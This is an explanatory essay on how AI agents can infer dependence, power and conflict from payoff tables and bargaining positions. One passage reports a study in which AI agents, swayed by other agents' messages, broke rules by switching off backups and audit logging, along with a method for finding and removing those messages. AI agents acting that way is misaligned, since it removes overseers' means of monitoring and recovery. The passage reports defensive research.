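# How AI agents can infer interdependence, power and conflict in interactions and adjust to promote cooperation

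## What an agent has to know about an interaction

Interdependence is how each party's actions in an interaction affect its own outcomes and those of the others. Psychologists and game theorists describe it mainly by how much each party's outcome depends on what the others do (mutual dependence), how much control one party has over another's outcome (power), and how far the outcomes that are better for one party are worse for another (conflict of interests). People judge these things all the time, mostly without noticing. Software agents that book, buy, negotiate and divide up work with people and other agents have to make the same judgements, usually without anyone giving them the answers.

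Suppose an assistant books microscope time for one of two laboratory teams. If an equally good microscope is free next door, the teams do not depend on each other, and the assistant should take the slot its own team likes best. If there is only one microscope and it needs two hours to cool down before use, both teams save time by booking back to back. The teams then depend on each other but want the same thing, so the assistant should announce its slot early and let the other team book the one after it. But if both teams need Tuesday morning for the same deadline, announcing early would claim the slot at the other team's expense, and offering to alternate would work better.

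An agent also has to know who holds more power. If the other team owns the microscope and can cancel any booking, the assistant can't credibly threaten to retaliate. It has to offer something the owners value or consider its outside option, which is what its team can get without an agreement, such as paid time at a commercial laboratory. If the assistant's own team owns the microscope, the other team may accept a 3 a.m. slot without complaint because it cannot refuse, so its agreement is poor evidence that the slot suits it.

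### Payoffs and best responses

The outcome matrix is the standard tool for making such differences exact. It is a table that gives every party's payoff for every combination of actions, with larger numbers for better outcomes. Molho and Balliet point out in *Navigating Interdependent Social Situations* that an outcome can be money, reputation or a feeling. Much of the theory relies on two small games. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

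| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A party's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response both to cooperation (5 instead of 3) and to defection (1 instead of 0). Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is a social dilemma because each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Predicting the partner's move doesn't help a purely self-interested player in a single round, because defecting is best either way.

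In the stag hunt, a hunter's best choice depends on what it expects its partner to do. Each hunter does best by matching the other, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes. Game theorists call such a pair of mutual best responses a Nash equilibrium. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare always yields 3, so stag is the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. Two hunters who both prefer the stag can therefore both settle for hare, even if each only moderately doubts the other. The stag hunt is not a social dilemma by the definition above, because nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting stag.

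Both games are mixed-motive interactions, in which interests are partly shared and partly opposed, though the stag hunt only just qualifies (the lone stag hunter gets 0 while the partner with the hare gets 3). *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) places this class between pure common interest, where any gain for one party is a gain for the others, and pure conflict, where any gain is a loss to the other side. This middle class is very broad. If each player ranks the four cells from best to worst, there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables, or 144 if tables that differ only in how the actions are labelled count as the same. The overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

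Another count, which Molho and Balliet take from Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, comes to 78 because it also treats games that differ only by swapping the players as the same game. Of these, 66 are asymmetric. The symmetric games in textbooks are therefore exceptions, at least among possible games, and an agent has no good reason to assume that the other side's position mirrors its own.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can make cooperation worthwhile, even with the same payoffs in each round, because each choice can affect how the partner acts later. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and never afterwards. Steady cooperation then earns an expected total of 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation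 does at least as well when δ is one half or more, and at exactly one half both plans earn an expected total of 6.

Dafoe and colleagues point out that better insight into the other player can sometimes undermine cooperation. Their example is a repeated game in which both players know which round is the last, know that the other knows it, and so on through enough levels. The players can then reason backwards. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has one in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the first round.

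### Four tasks that people run together

An agent in the middle of an interaction sees behavior, such as somebody turning down a request, rather than a table of payoffs. To act sensibly, it has to infer the structure of the interaction and the other party's motives, choose a response and, where it can, consider changing the situation. An agent can do one of these well and another badly, so they are better treated separately than lumped together as "social intelligence".

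Structure and motives are the easiest to confuse. In a stag hunt, a partner who hunts hare may fully share the agent's goal and merely doubt that the agent will turn up. A partner who defects in the prisoner's dilemma may bear no ill will and just be following its payoffs. A partner who wants the agent to lose might make either move. Reassurance could fix the first case, but it would not change the incentive in the second. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) similarly sorts failures among AI systems by the agents' incentives, into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

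Interdependence theory, the branch of social psychology that studies outcome matrices, distinguishes the *given* situation from the *effective* situation (Gaines, 2016, *Personality and Close Relationship Processes*). The given situation is the set of gains and losses a person faces before any concern for the partner. The effective situation is what remains after wider concerns have reshaped those preferences, and it is the one that directs behaviour. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma care about the partner's payoff exactly as much as their own, so that each adds the two numbers in a cell. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to each, a cell with one defector is worth 5, and mutual defection is worth 2, so cooperating is the best response whatever the partner does. An observer who sees these two cooperate cannot tell from that alone whether they care about each other's payoffs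 or whether the observer had the payoffs wrong.

An agent has decent reasons to work out the structure of an interaction before assessing its partner. Molho and Balliet argue that structure determines which facts about the partner are useful. Where interests conflict, a partner's concern for others helps predict what the partner will do. Where interests correspond, competence and experience are more informative. Structure also predicts behaviour directly. In experiments they review, people cooperated more often in assurance games, such as the stag hunt, than in prisoner's dilemmas.

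An agent's choice of response also depends on its own objective. If it cares only about its own score, its best choice in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, even when it understands the situation perfectly and correctly predicts that its partner will trust it. Accurate inference makes cooperation possible where it would otherwise fail by accident, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to cooperate.

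The remaining option is to change the situation. An enforceable penalty of more than 2 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma makes cooperation the best response to either move. Alternatively, one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, so that the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

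Some experimental support comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which compares language models across four social dilemmas on a scale where 0 is the outcome if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome. The models' average score varied widely with the mechanism added to the game: 0.072 with none, 0.587 with repeated play, 0.695 with a mediator (a third party that helps others reach or keep an agreement), and 0.801 with contracts.

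An agent also has to know who is entitled to change the situation. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the individual perspective, which serves one party's goals in a cooperative setting, from the planner perspective, which serves the welfare of a whole population and works through rules and institutions. The assistant that books for one team has the individual perspective and can only propose a rota. If the department put it in charge of both teams' bookings, it would have the planner perspective and could introduce the rota itself.

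### Where the ideas come from

In psychology, this goes back to Kurt Lewin, whose field theory of the 1930s and 1940s treated behaviour as a joint product of the person and the surroundings. Harold Kelley and John Thibaut extended the idea to pairs in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). They pointed out that in an ordinary psychology experiment, the experimenter controls the subject's rewards and the subject has no control in return. When two subjects interact, each one's behaviour is both a response and a stimulus to the other, so it cannot be separated into causes and effects in the usual way. Thibaut and Kelley therefore treated the possibilities for reciprocal control as the variable, and laid them out in a matrix of everything the two people might do together.

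Thibaut and Kelley also insisted on keeping the objective structure of an interaction separate from people's perception of it. They argued that one can study errors of perception only with an independent description of what there was to perceive. Likewise, nobody can score a machine's guesses without a known matrix to compare them against.

In a second book, published in 1978, Kelley and Thibaut divided the variation in each person's payoffs into three parts, due to the person's own action (own control), the partner's action (partner control) and the combination of the two (joint control). From the proportions among these parts, they derived four dimensions on which situations differ. They let payoffs vary continuously, whereas Rapoport and Guyer had used only rankings. This matters because two prisoner's dilemmas with identical rankings can differ widely in how much each player's payoff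 depends on the other's choice.

Kelley and colleagues added two more dimensions in 2003. The definitions below follow *How Do People Think About Interdependence?* (Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues, 2018), which also presents a questionnaire based on them, the Situational Interdependence Scale. The microscope examples are only illustrations.

| Dimension | What varies | At the microscope |
|---|---|---|
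| Mutual dependence (1978) | How much each party's outcome rests on what each party does | Whether there is a second instrument |
| Power (1978) | How far one party controls its own and the other's outcomes while the other has no such control | Whether one team can cancel the other's bookings |
| Conflict (1978) | How far the action that is best for one party is worst for the other | Whether both teams need the same morning |
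| Coordination (1978) | Whether a party can do better by fitting its action to the other's | Whether back-to-back slots save cooling time |
| Future interdependence (2003) | How far conduct now affects behaviour and outcomes later | Whether the teams will share the room next year |
| Information certainty (2003) | How well each party knows what the other wants and how their actions affect each other | Whether either team has seen the other's deadlines |

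For decades, experiments built on these ideas mostly told people the payoffs. People rarely know them outside the laboratory, and Molho and Balliet (2017) compare three accounts of how they manage without this information. The first is that people learn from experience and repeat what worked in similar situations. The second is that they match new situations to mental templates. The third, functional interdependence theory, holds that human ancestors hunted, shared food, raised children and fought under widely varying degrees of dependence, power and conflict, and that even a rough ability to tell these apart would have been an advantage. Evolution should therefore have left people with specialised mechanisms that continually estimate each of the four 1978 dimensions. These estimates start from what a person knows about the partner, such as kinship or strength, and change with cues; an angry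 reply, for example, raises the estimate of conflict.

The proposal that people infer structure from cues is testable and seems likely to be broadly right. Its evolutionary part is much harder to establish, because a person who had learned the same cues from childhood would behave in much the same way. Learning clearly plays a part. Martin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2014), whose experiments Molho and Balliet describe, found that cooperation rose as players received more information about their interdependence. The clearest gain came when players who had known only that another person was involved began to see both sides' actions and outcomes as they happened. The origin of the human ability hardly matters for building a machine, but the proposal suggests that a machine should estimate dependence, power, conflict and coordination separately, each from its own evidence. The roboticists Alan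 Wagner and Ronald Arkin had already used interdependence theory's matrices in a robot.

Much of the celebrated work on games in artificial intelligence concerned chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues analysed citations and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers. In their 2020 agenda, they asked the field to turn towards games in which players can gain from cooperating, and they put "understanding" first among the capabilities that agents would need, ahead of communication, commitment and institutions.

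The agenda defines understanding broadly, as adequately taking into account the consequences of actions, another agent's behaviour, or the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. This doesn't require deliberate reasoning, so a habit that evolution or training has fitted to other agents' behaviour also counts. The agenda divides understanding into knowledge of the world, of behaviour, of preferences and of recursive beliefs (what one party believes about the other's beliefs). In one example, a researcher is happy to work on either of two problems as long as a particular colleague joins in, while the colleague strictly prefers the first. If the flexible researcher doesn't know this and picks the second, both lose, although their interests never conflicted.

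Dafoe and colleagues note that this kind of understanding is not always enough. Two stag hunters can know every payoff in the table and still need a way to settle on hunting the stag. The list Dafoe and colleagues give also has no separate entry for dependence or power. An agent that knows what each action does and what each party prefers can calculate both, and the 1978 division into own, partner and joint control is still the natural place to start.

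## Mutual dependence

Kelley and Thibaut (1978) measured the degree of mutual dependence by splitting the variation in each party's payoffs into the parts controlled by that party, by their partner and by both jointly.

### Splitting a payoff table

The arithmetic is the same as in a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effects of two factors on a measurement. Here the factors are the two parties' actions, and the measurement is one party's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the row player's four payoffs (3, 0, 5 and 1) average 2.25.

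Own control is the effect of the player's own action on its payoff. Across the partner's two actions, the player averages 1.5 when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, which is 0.75 below or above the overall average of 2.25. Partner control is the effect of the partner's action. The player averages 4 when the partner cooperates and 0.5 when the partner defects, which is 1.75 above or below the overall average. Joint control is the effect of the combination of actions beyond these two separate effects. For mutual cooperation, the overall average and the separate effects add up to 2.25 − 0.75 + 1.75 = 3.25, but the payoff is 3, so joint control is −0.25.

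| Own action, partner's action | Average | Own | Partner | Joint | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2.25 | −0.75 | +1.75 | −0.25 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 2.25 | −0.75 | −1.75 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2.25 | +0.75 | +1.75 | +0.25 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 2.25 | +0.75 | −1.75 | −0.25 | 1 |

The squares of the three shifts are 0.5625, 3.0625 and 0.0625. Their sum, 3.6875, equals the variance of the four payoffs, so dividing each square by this sum gives that shift's share of the variance. The same steps for the stag hunt give shifts of 0.5, 1 and 1.

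| Share of payoff variance | Own control | Partner control | Joint control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| Stag hunt | 11% | 44% | 44% |

A party's dependence is the part of the variance that involves the partner at all. Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, write it as

$$\alpha = \frac{PC^2 + JC^2}{OC^2 + PC^2 + JC^2}$$

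where *OC*, *PC* and *JC* stand for own, partner and joint control (their own symbol for the first is *BC*). It runs from 0 for an independent party to 1 for a wholly dependent one, and comes to 0.85 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.89 in the stag hunt. Both games are symmetric, so the column player gets the same numbers. In other games each party needs its own calculation, and dependence is mutual only as far as both values are high.

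Wagner and Arkin tested the formula in a simulated chemical spill, where an autonomous robot and a human-operated one each chose between rescuing victims and clearing hazards. When the two could work separately, the autonomous robot's α was 0. When victims needed cleaning before rescue, the robots scored only if both chose the same task, and α rose to 0.76 with five hazards and two victims. One version of the autonomous robot always maximised its own payoff, while another maximised the combined payoff whenever α reached 0.75 and the two robots' interests broadly agreed. Over thirty trials of the dependent task, the second version rescued ten more victims than the first. The two versions did equally well in the independent task. Wagner and Arkin supplied the payoff formulas, so the results are evidence that α is useful to a robot that already has the payoff table, but they don't show that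 a robot can work out the table for itself.

### Exchange and coordination

The two example games have almost the same total dependence but call for quite different conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1.5 on average and raises the partner's by 3.5. Each player wants something that only the other can provide. The players therefore need to exchange cooperation, either in the same round or across rounds, because only the partner's cooperation can make up for what a player loses by cooperating.

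In the stag hunt, joint control is as large as partner control. Matching the partner adds 1 to a hunter's payoff and failing to match subtracts 1, so the hunter mostly needs to know what the partner will do. The hunters need to coordinate, and an honest announcement may be enough. In any two-by-two table, a party's best action changes with the partner's action exactly when the party's joint control is larger than its own control. Joint control is larger in the stag hunt (1 against 0.5) but not in the prisoner's dilemma (0.25 against 0.75).

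*An Atlas of Interpersonal Situations* (Kelley, Holmes and colleagues, 2003) builds every possible two-by-two table by combining the three kinds of control. Its *Entry #2* illustrates pure partner control with two siblings poking each other in the back seat of a car. Neither can dodge, so each one's comfort depends entirely on the other, and partner control is 100%. *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, by Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, gives an example of pure joint control in which two robots operate a two-man saw. Each can push or pull, and each scores 1 if the saw moves, which it does only when one pushes while the other pulls. Neither robot's action has any effect on average, so if both chose at random, a robot that checked whether its score went up when its partner pushed would find no difference, even though it depends on its partner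 completely.

People seem to be poor at telling exchange from coordination. Gerpott and colleagues found that people could reliably tell situations apart on five of the theory's six dimensions, but not on coordination. A machine that learned about interdependence only from human descriptions would probably miss the difference too, and would do better to calculate it from payoffs where it can.

### What the shares assume

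The calculation gives all four cells equal weight, as if each player chose by tossing a coin. If the partner in the prisoner's dilemma instead cooperates 90% of the time, weighting the cells by how often they occur cuts partner control from 83% to 54% and raises own control from 15% to 45%, even though the payoffs are the same. If the partner always cooperated, partner control would be zero. An agent can therefore use equal weights to assess how much its partner could affect its payoffs, and frequency weights to explain why those payoffs have varied so far.

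The result also changes with the list of actions. Suppose each stag hunter can also stay at home for a payoff of 0, and a partner who stays at home is no more help in catching a stag than one who hunts hare. No sensible hunter would stay at home, since hunting hare always yields 3. But adding the option cuts a hunter's dependence from 89% to 44%, because hunters can now greatly reduce their payoffs through their own choice. An agent should use its judgement to leave out options that nobody would seriously consider, since the formula doesn't exclude them.

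Borden (1983), in *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples*, found a subtler version of this problem in two outcome tables that Kelley had used as examples. In the first, each partner either cleans the flat or does something else. The man might rate the outcomes +3 if both clean, −6 if he cleans alone, +8 if she cleans alone and −1 if nobody does, which gives 24% own control, 76% partner control and no joint control. In the second, each partner goes either to the film he prefers or to the one she prefers. Matching actions always mean an evening together in the film table, but in the cleaning table they may mean that neither cleans and the two go off separately. Joint control therefore measures something psychologically different in each table, even though the formula is identical.

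Borden also objects to the comparison with analysis of variance, which normally uses many measurements per cell to estimate effects despite noise. An outcome matrix has only one number per cell. The shares describe that table exactly, so they come with no margin of error, and any mistake in the payoffs carries over into them. They also leave out how much is at stake, since multiplying every payoff by a hundred doesn't change them.

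A payoff table for a single round can miss dependence that builds up through shared surroundings. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) trains agents on HarvestPatch, a game in which five players collect apples that regrow only while other apples remain nearby. Taking the last apple in a patch has little effect on the other players' scores at that moment, but the patch never recovers. To capture this, the table's actions must be strategies for the whole game and its payoffs must be long-run totals.

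### Influence, correlation and shared goals

An agent can depend on a partner who has no influence on its behaviour. *Subjective Interdependence and Prosocial Behaviour* (Columbus and Molho, 2021) defines interdependence as mutual control over *outcomes*, and treats control over another person's options as important only insofar as it affects outcomes. For example, a player who defects in every round of the prisoner's dilemma is still 85% dependent on its partner. Advice is a harder case, because the answer depends on what the payoff table lists. Suppose a colleague warns the booking assistant that the microscope will be out of order on Tuesday, and the assistant books Wednesday instead. If the table lists only bookings, the colleague has no control over the assistant's payoff, since a Tuesday booking is equally bad with or without the warning. If it lists plans, such as "book Tuesday unless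 warned", the colleague's decision to speak up changes the payoff, so the assistant depends on the colleague. The table of plans is better here, because the assistant would have booked the wrong day without the warning.

Correlated outcomes are no safer as a sign. Two ice-cream sellers on the same beach both lose money when it rains, though neither affects the other. The siblings in the car are the harder case. If poking costs nothing to the one who pokes, their payoffs have a correlation of exactly zero across the four cells, because each payoff depends on a different person's choice. An agent that looked only for payoffs moving together would pick out the sellers and miss the siblings, at least until the siblings began to retaliate. (Payoff correlation is more useful as a measure of conflict.)

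Shared goals make it hard to separate one agent's outcome from another's. Rudolph and colleagues note that if all agents receive the same reward, a method for detecting influence can show only which of them affect the overall result. A shared goal can also create dependence that is absent from the material situation. Imagine two fruit pickers in separate orchards, each earning 3 for working and 0 for idling. Neither depends on the other. If one of them comes to value the other's earnings as much as its own, its payoffs become 6 if both work, 3 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so half of their variation now comes from the other picker. This picker is still independent under its given payoffs, which are its earnings alone, but it is dependent under its effective payoffs, which include the value it places on the other's earnings. An agent needs the given payoffs to work out how the other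 picker can affect this one's earnings, while the effective payoffs are better for predicting what this picker will do.

### More than two parties

With several parties, one can record dependence in a matrix with a row for each party and a column for each party it might depend on. An entry could be the share of the row party's payoff variance that involves the column party's action, alone or in combination with others. The entries in a row can then add up to more than 100%, because an effect that requires two parties counts in both columns. The matrix is usually asymmetric, since a party can depend on another that doesn't depend on it.

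Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, put a matrix of this shape at the centre of twenty simulated environments for testing learning agents in mixed-motive settings. Their entries mean something else, however. $D_{ij}$ is the weight that agent *i* puts on agent *j*'s payoff, so that with $\pi$ for each agent's own payoff, agent *i* maximises

$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \neq i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j$$

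For a joint venture between Sony and Samsung that made LCD screens, they set Sony's weight on Samsung at 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony at 0.64, because Sony relied more on Samsung's factories than the reverse. Measured as a percentage of variance, these weights would produce dependence of 43% and 29% for two parties whose payoffs are equally variable and otherwise unconnected.

Turning dependence into a weight of this kind also relies on the strong assumption that a party that needs another will wish it well. With these weights in the prisoner's dilemma, Sony would cooperate whatever Samsung did, and Samsung would do best by defecting. That could be a fair model of a firm that would suffer if its supplier went bankrupt, but it is a poor model of one whose supplier can profit at its expense. The simulated venture scored 98.3% on a sixty-item comparison with the historical record, which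 supports the environment as a whole but gives much less support to treating reliance and goodwill as the same thing.

Older work on dependence networks by Jaime Sichman, Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi starts from agents' abilities instead of payoffs. In these networks, one agent depends on another for a goal if reaching it takes an action that the first cannot perform and the second can. Each link records the goal and the action, so the network shows whether two agents need each other for the same goal, which is close to coordination, or for different goals, which gives them something to exchange. It also shows whether an agent needs several others at once or any one of them.

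A matrix of pairs loses that last distinction. A workshop that needs both a driver and a van owner is jointly dependent on them, and its deliveries stop if it loses either. A workshop that can use either of two couriers is redundantly dependent on them, and its deliveries stop only if it loses both. If a delivery is worth 1, the payoffs with both helpers, only one, only the other, and neither are 1, 0, 0, 0 in the first case and 1, 1, 1, 0 in the second. In both cases, each helper accounts for a third of the variance and their joint effect for the remaining third, and only the sign of the joint effect differs.

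Taking away one helper at a time does separate the two workshops, but in a misleading way, because the second appears not to need either courier. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, ran into the same problem with messages. When several AI agents exchange messages and one of them then breaks a rule, which messages was the decision resting on? The outcome here is a model's support for an action (the log-odds that it takes this action over a specified alternative) and not anybody's payoff, but the logic is the same. Let *h*(*S*) be the support when the model sees only the set of messages *S*, and *M* the full set. Each message *i* then has two scores:

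$$\text{necessity: } \delta_i = h(M) - h(M \setminus \{i\}) \qquad \text{sufficiency: } s_i = h(\{i\}) - h(\varnothing)$$

Necessity is the support lost when the message alone is removed, and sufficiency is the support gained when it alone is present.

| Dependence | Necessary by itself | Sufficient by itself | Smallest removal that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single: A | A | A | A |
| Joint: A and B | A, B | Neither | A or B |
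| Redundant: A or B | Neither | A, B | Both |
| Mixed: A with either B or C | A | None | A |

Testing every combination of messages in a long conversation would take too many runs, so the method uses these scores and two searches to shortlist at most eight messages, then tests every combination of those. Chidichimo planted supporting messages in conversations about tasks such as switching off backups. With redundant pairs, the deciding model broke the rule 99% of the time. Removing the single most necessary message lowered violations only to 81%, while removing the group chosen by the method lowered them to 7%. With three interchangeable messages, removing the single message did not reduce violations (99%), while removing the group lowered them to 10%.

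Redundancy was also common in unscripted conversations. Agents in a simulated software deployment had a rule to keep audit logging on, but switched it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, the method classed 61% as redundant, 17% as mixed and 5% as joint. In the redundant cases, removing the most necessary message left 93% of the violations in place.

With joint dependence, by contrast, removing any one essential message stops the violation, so an intervention can succeed without revealing what else the decision depended on. On tasks Chidichimo had held back from development, the method identified exactly the right messages in only 62% of joint pairs.

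## Power over outcomes

Power, or control over another party's outcomes, is asymmetric when one party depends on the other much more than the reverse. For example, a team that owns the only microscope has more power than a team that borrows it.

### The other side of dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, a paper on which sociologists have built a large literature about exchange, made the link to dependence an equation. The power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A:

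$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}$$

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. A's power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A, or $P_{AB} - P_{BA}$. Both can have a great deal of power even when this advantage is zero, as with two business partners who could each ruin the other.

Emerson treats power as a property of a relation, so calling somebody powerful is incomplete without saying over whom. In his example, two children, A and B, are each other's only playmate and take turns choosing the game. A third child then moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A alone. A now needs B less, and Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate, although neither A nor B has changed and the third child may never be there when they play. An agent that watches only one pair can therefore miss where the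 power comes from.

A payoff table shows how large the asymmetry is. Suppose cooperating lowers a party's own payoff by 4 and raises the partner's by 15 when the stronger party cooperates, but by only 5 when the weaker party does. The table lists the stronger party's payoff first.

| | Weaker cooperates | Weaker defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Stronger cooperates** | 1, 11 | −4, 15 |
| **Stronger defects** | 5, −4 | 0, 0 |

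Partner control accounts for 93% of the variance in the weaker party's payoff and 61% of the variance in the stronger party's. These percentages understate the gap in power because each is a share of the variance in that party's own payoff. The stronger party can change its partner's payoff by 15, while the weaker party can change its partner's by only 5. An agent assessing relative power should compare these amounts, as long as both payoffs are in a common unit such as money.

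Many political scientists use "power" to mean control over another's behaviour, which takes more than control over their outcomes. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) collects definitions of power, including Robert Dahl's, on which A has power over B if it can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Samuel Bowles's narrower definition requires that A can do this by imposing or threatening sanctions, in a way that serves A's interests, and that B can't do the same to A. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a lot of control over the other's payoff but none over the other's choice, because each does best by defecting whatever the other does. To influence that choice, a player has to make its own action depend on the other's, through a promise, a threat or a habit of reciprocity.

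### Status, manner and wealth

Status is respect or rank in other people's eyes. It often accompanies power but is distinct from it. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people deferred to higher-status partners even when the experimenters had assigned status arbitrarily. That status gave its holders no extra control over anyone's payoff until others began to defer to them.

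Status can even be a sign that a power advantage is shrinking. Emerson lists four ways to reduce such an advantage. The weaker party can want less, find alternatives, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. The microscope's borrowers could redesign their experiment to need fewer images, buy time at a commercial laboratory, credit the owners prominently in their papers, or negotiate together with all the other borrowers. The third method often uses prestige, which is easy to give and which many people value highly. Owners who come to rely on the credit depend more on the borrowers, which reduces the owners' advantage.

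A dominant manner is just as uncertain a guide. Emerson treats power as a potential, which shows only when its holder demands something that the other would rather refuse. A team with no alternatives may bluster, while owners who know that nobody else has a microscope can afford to be polite. (How far power does show in speech is a separate, empirical question.)

Wealth gives a party power only through what it lets that party provide, withhold or do without. A lender has power over a builder who can't borrow elsewhere, but loses most of it when a competing lender opens nearby, even if the first lender is as rich as before. Power also extends only to certain demands. In another of Emerson's examples, a dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time but can't make the lecturer polish the dean's car, because the rest of the faculty would back the dean about the grades but side with the lecturer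 about the car.

### Outside options in bargaining

Economists often locate power in what each party would get without a deal. Suppose two parties can share 100 if they agree on a division, and that A's outside option is worth $d_A$ and B's is worth $d_B$. A minimum condition on any agreement, which *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) lists among John Nash's axioms for bargaining, is that each party gets at least its best payoff without cooperation. Nash's solution then picks the division that maximises the product of the two gains over the outside options. If both parties simply value money, A receives

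$$x_A = d_A + \frac{100 - d_A - d_B}{2}$$

Each party gets its outside option plus half of whatever is left.

| A's option | B's option | Split (A/B) | Gain to each over its option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 50/50 | 30 |
| 30 | 20 | 55/45 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 45/55 | 35 |
| 20 | 10 | 55/45 | 35 |
| 40 | 40 | 50/50 | 10 |

Raising A's option by 10 gives A another 5, even if A never uses the option. Cutting B's option by 10 also gives A another 5. A party can therefore gain bargaining power by worsening the other's alternatives, for example by persuading the commercial laboratory to turn the other team away, although this creates no value for anyone.

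This account fits Emerson's closely. With options of 30 and 20, an even split would give A a gain of 20 and B a gain of 30, so B would need the deal more. Nash's solution moves money from B to A until both gain 25. Each would then lose the same amount if the deal collapsed, so an agent that checked only those losses would miss the asymmetry, which the price already reflects.

An agent also cannot work backwards from the split to the outside options. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) notes that Nash's model represents attitudes to risk through the shape of each party's utility. Suppose both outside options are 20, but A is cautious and values money by its square root, so that 100 is worth only twice as much as 25. The solution is then about 47/53, and A looks as if it had a slightly worse outside option. The solution also assumes both sides accept that they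 will get their outside options if talks fail. But an outside option of 30 is worse than the 50 that A could have had anyway, so B may reasonably doubt that A would walk away to take it.

### The ability to harm

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure power by how much damage another agent could do in one move. They call it one-step adversarial power. For agent *j*'s power over agent *i* in situation *s*, it is

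$$P_{j \to i}(s) = \big(r_i + \mathbb{E}[U_i(s')]\big) - \min_{a_j}\big(r_i^{a_j} + \mathbb{E}[U_i(s'_{a_j})]\big)$$

The first bracket is what *i* expects if everyone behaves as usual, counting both its reward now, $r_i$, and its later rewards from the next situation, $s'$. The second is what *i* would expect if *j* chose the action $a_j$ that is worst for *i* and then returned to its usual behaviour. Because later rewards count, the measure would include lasting damage, such as the loss of an apple patch in HarvestPatch.

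A single round has no later rewards, so the measure is how far the partner could lower a player's payoff by switching actions. The table shows this for the prisoner's dilemma, along with how far the partner could raise the payoff.

| Player's action, partner's action | Player's payoff | Partner could lower it by | Partner could raise it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 3 |
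| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The third column shows one-step adversarial power. It is 3 at mutual cooperation, where each player could betray the other. At mutual defection it is 0, although each player could still give the other 4 more by cooperating. The measure therefore includes threats but not withheld benefits.

In the two middle rows, one player exploits the other. The measure gives the victim a power of 4 because it could stop cooperating, and the exploiter a power of 0 because it can't lower the victim's payoff any further. This makes some sense, since the exploiter relies on its victim, but an agent that used the score to identify who was being mistreated would pick the exploiter. Adding the last two columns avoids this problem and gives the full range over which the partner can change the player's payoff.

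Li and Dennis designed the measure to find out what a team would lose if one member failed or turned hostile, and it suits that purpose. Their example is an assembly line, which is more efficient than separate work but stops if any one agent stops. Each agent on the line has power over all the others, even if they all want the same thing. Li and Dennis also use a small game to show that an agent can accept a smaller reward to be less exposed. One action earns 3 but lets the other player cut this to 0, while a second earns a guaranteed 2. They use the measure as a penalty in training, so that agents give up some reward to limit how much they depend on one another.

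### Influence on the result

An outcome that suits somebody is weak evidence that they brought it about. Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, imagine an alliance of a hawkish country, a dovish one and a moderate one, which settles on a moderate policy. The moderate country may have dominated the talks, or the other two may have compromised. To tell these apart, Görlach and Motz ask what would have happened if a party had wanted something else. With two players, their measure for player 1 is

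$$\rho_1 = \frac{v_1(u_1, u_2) - v_1(u_2, u_2)}{v_1(u_1, u_1) - v_1(u_2, u_2)}$$

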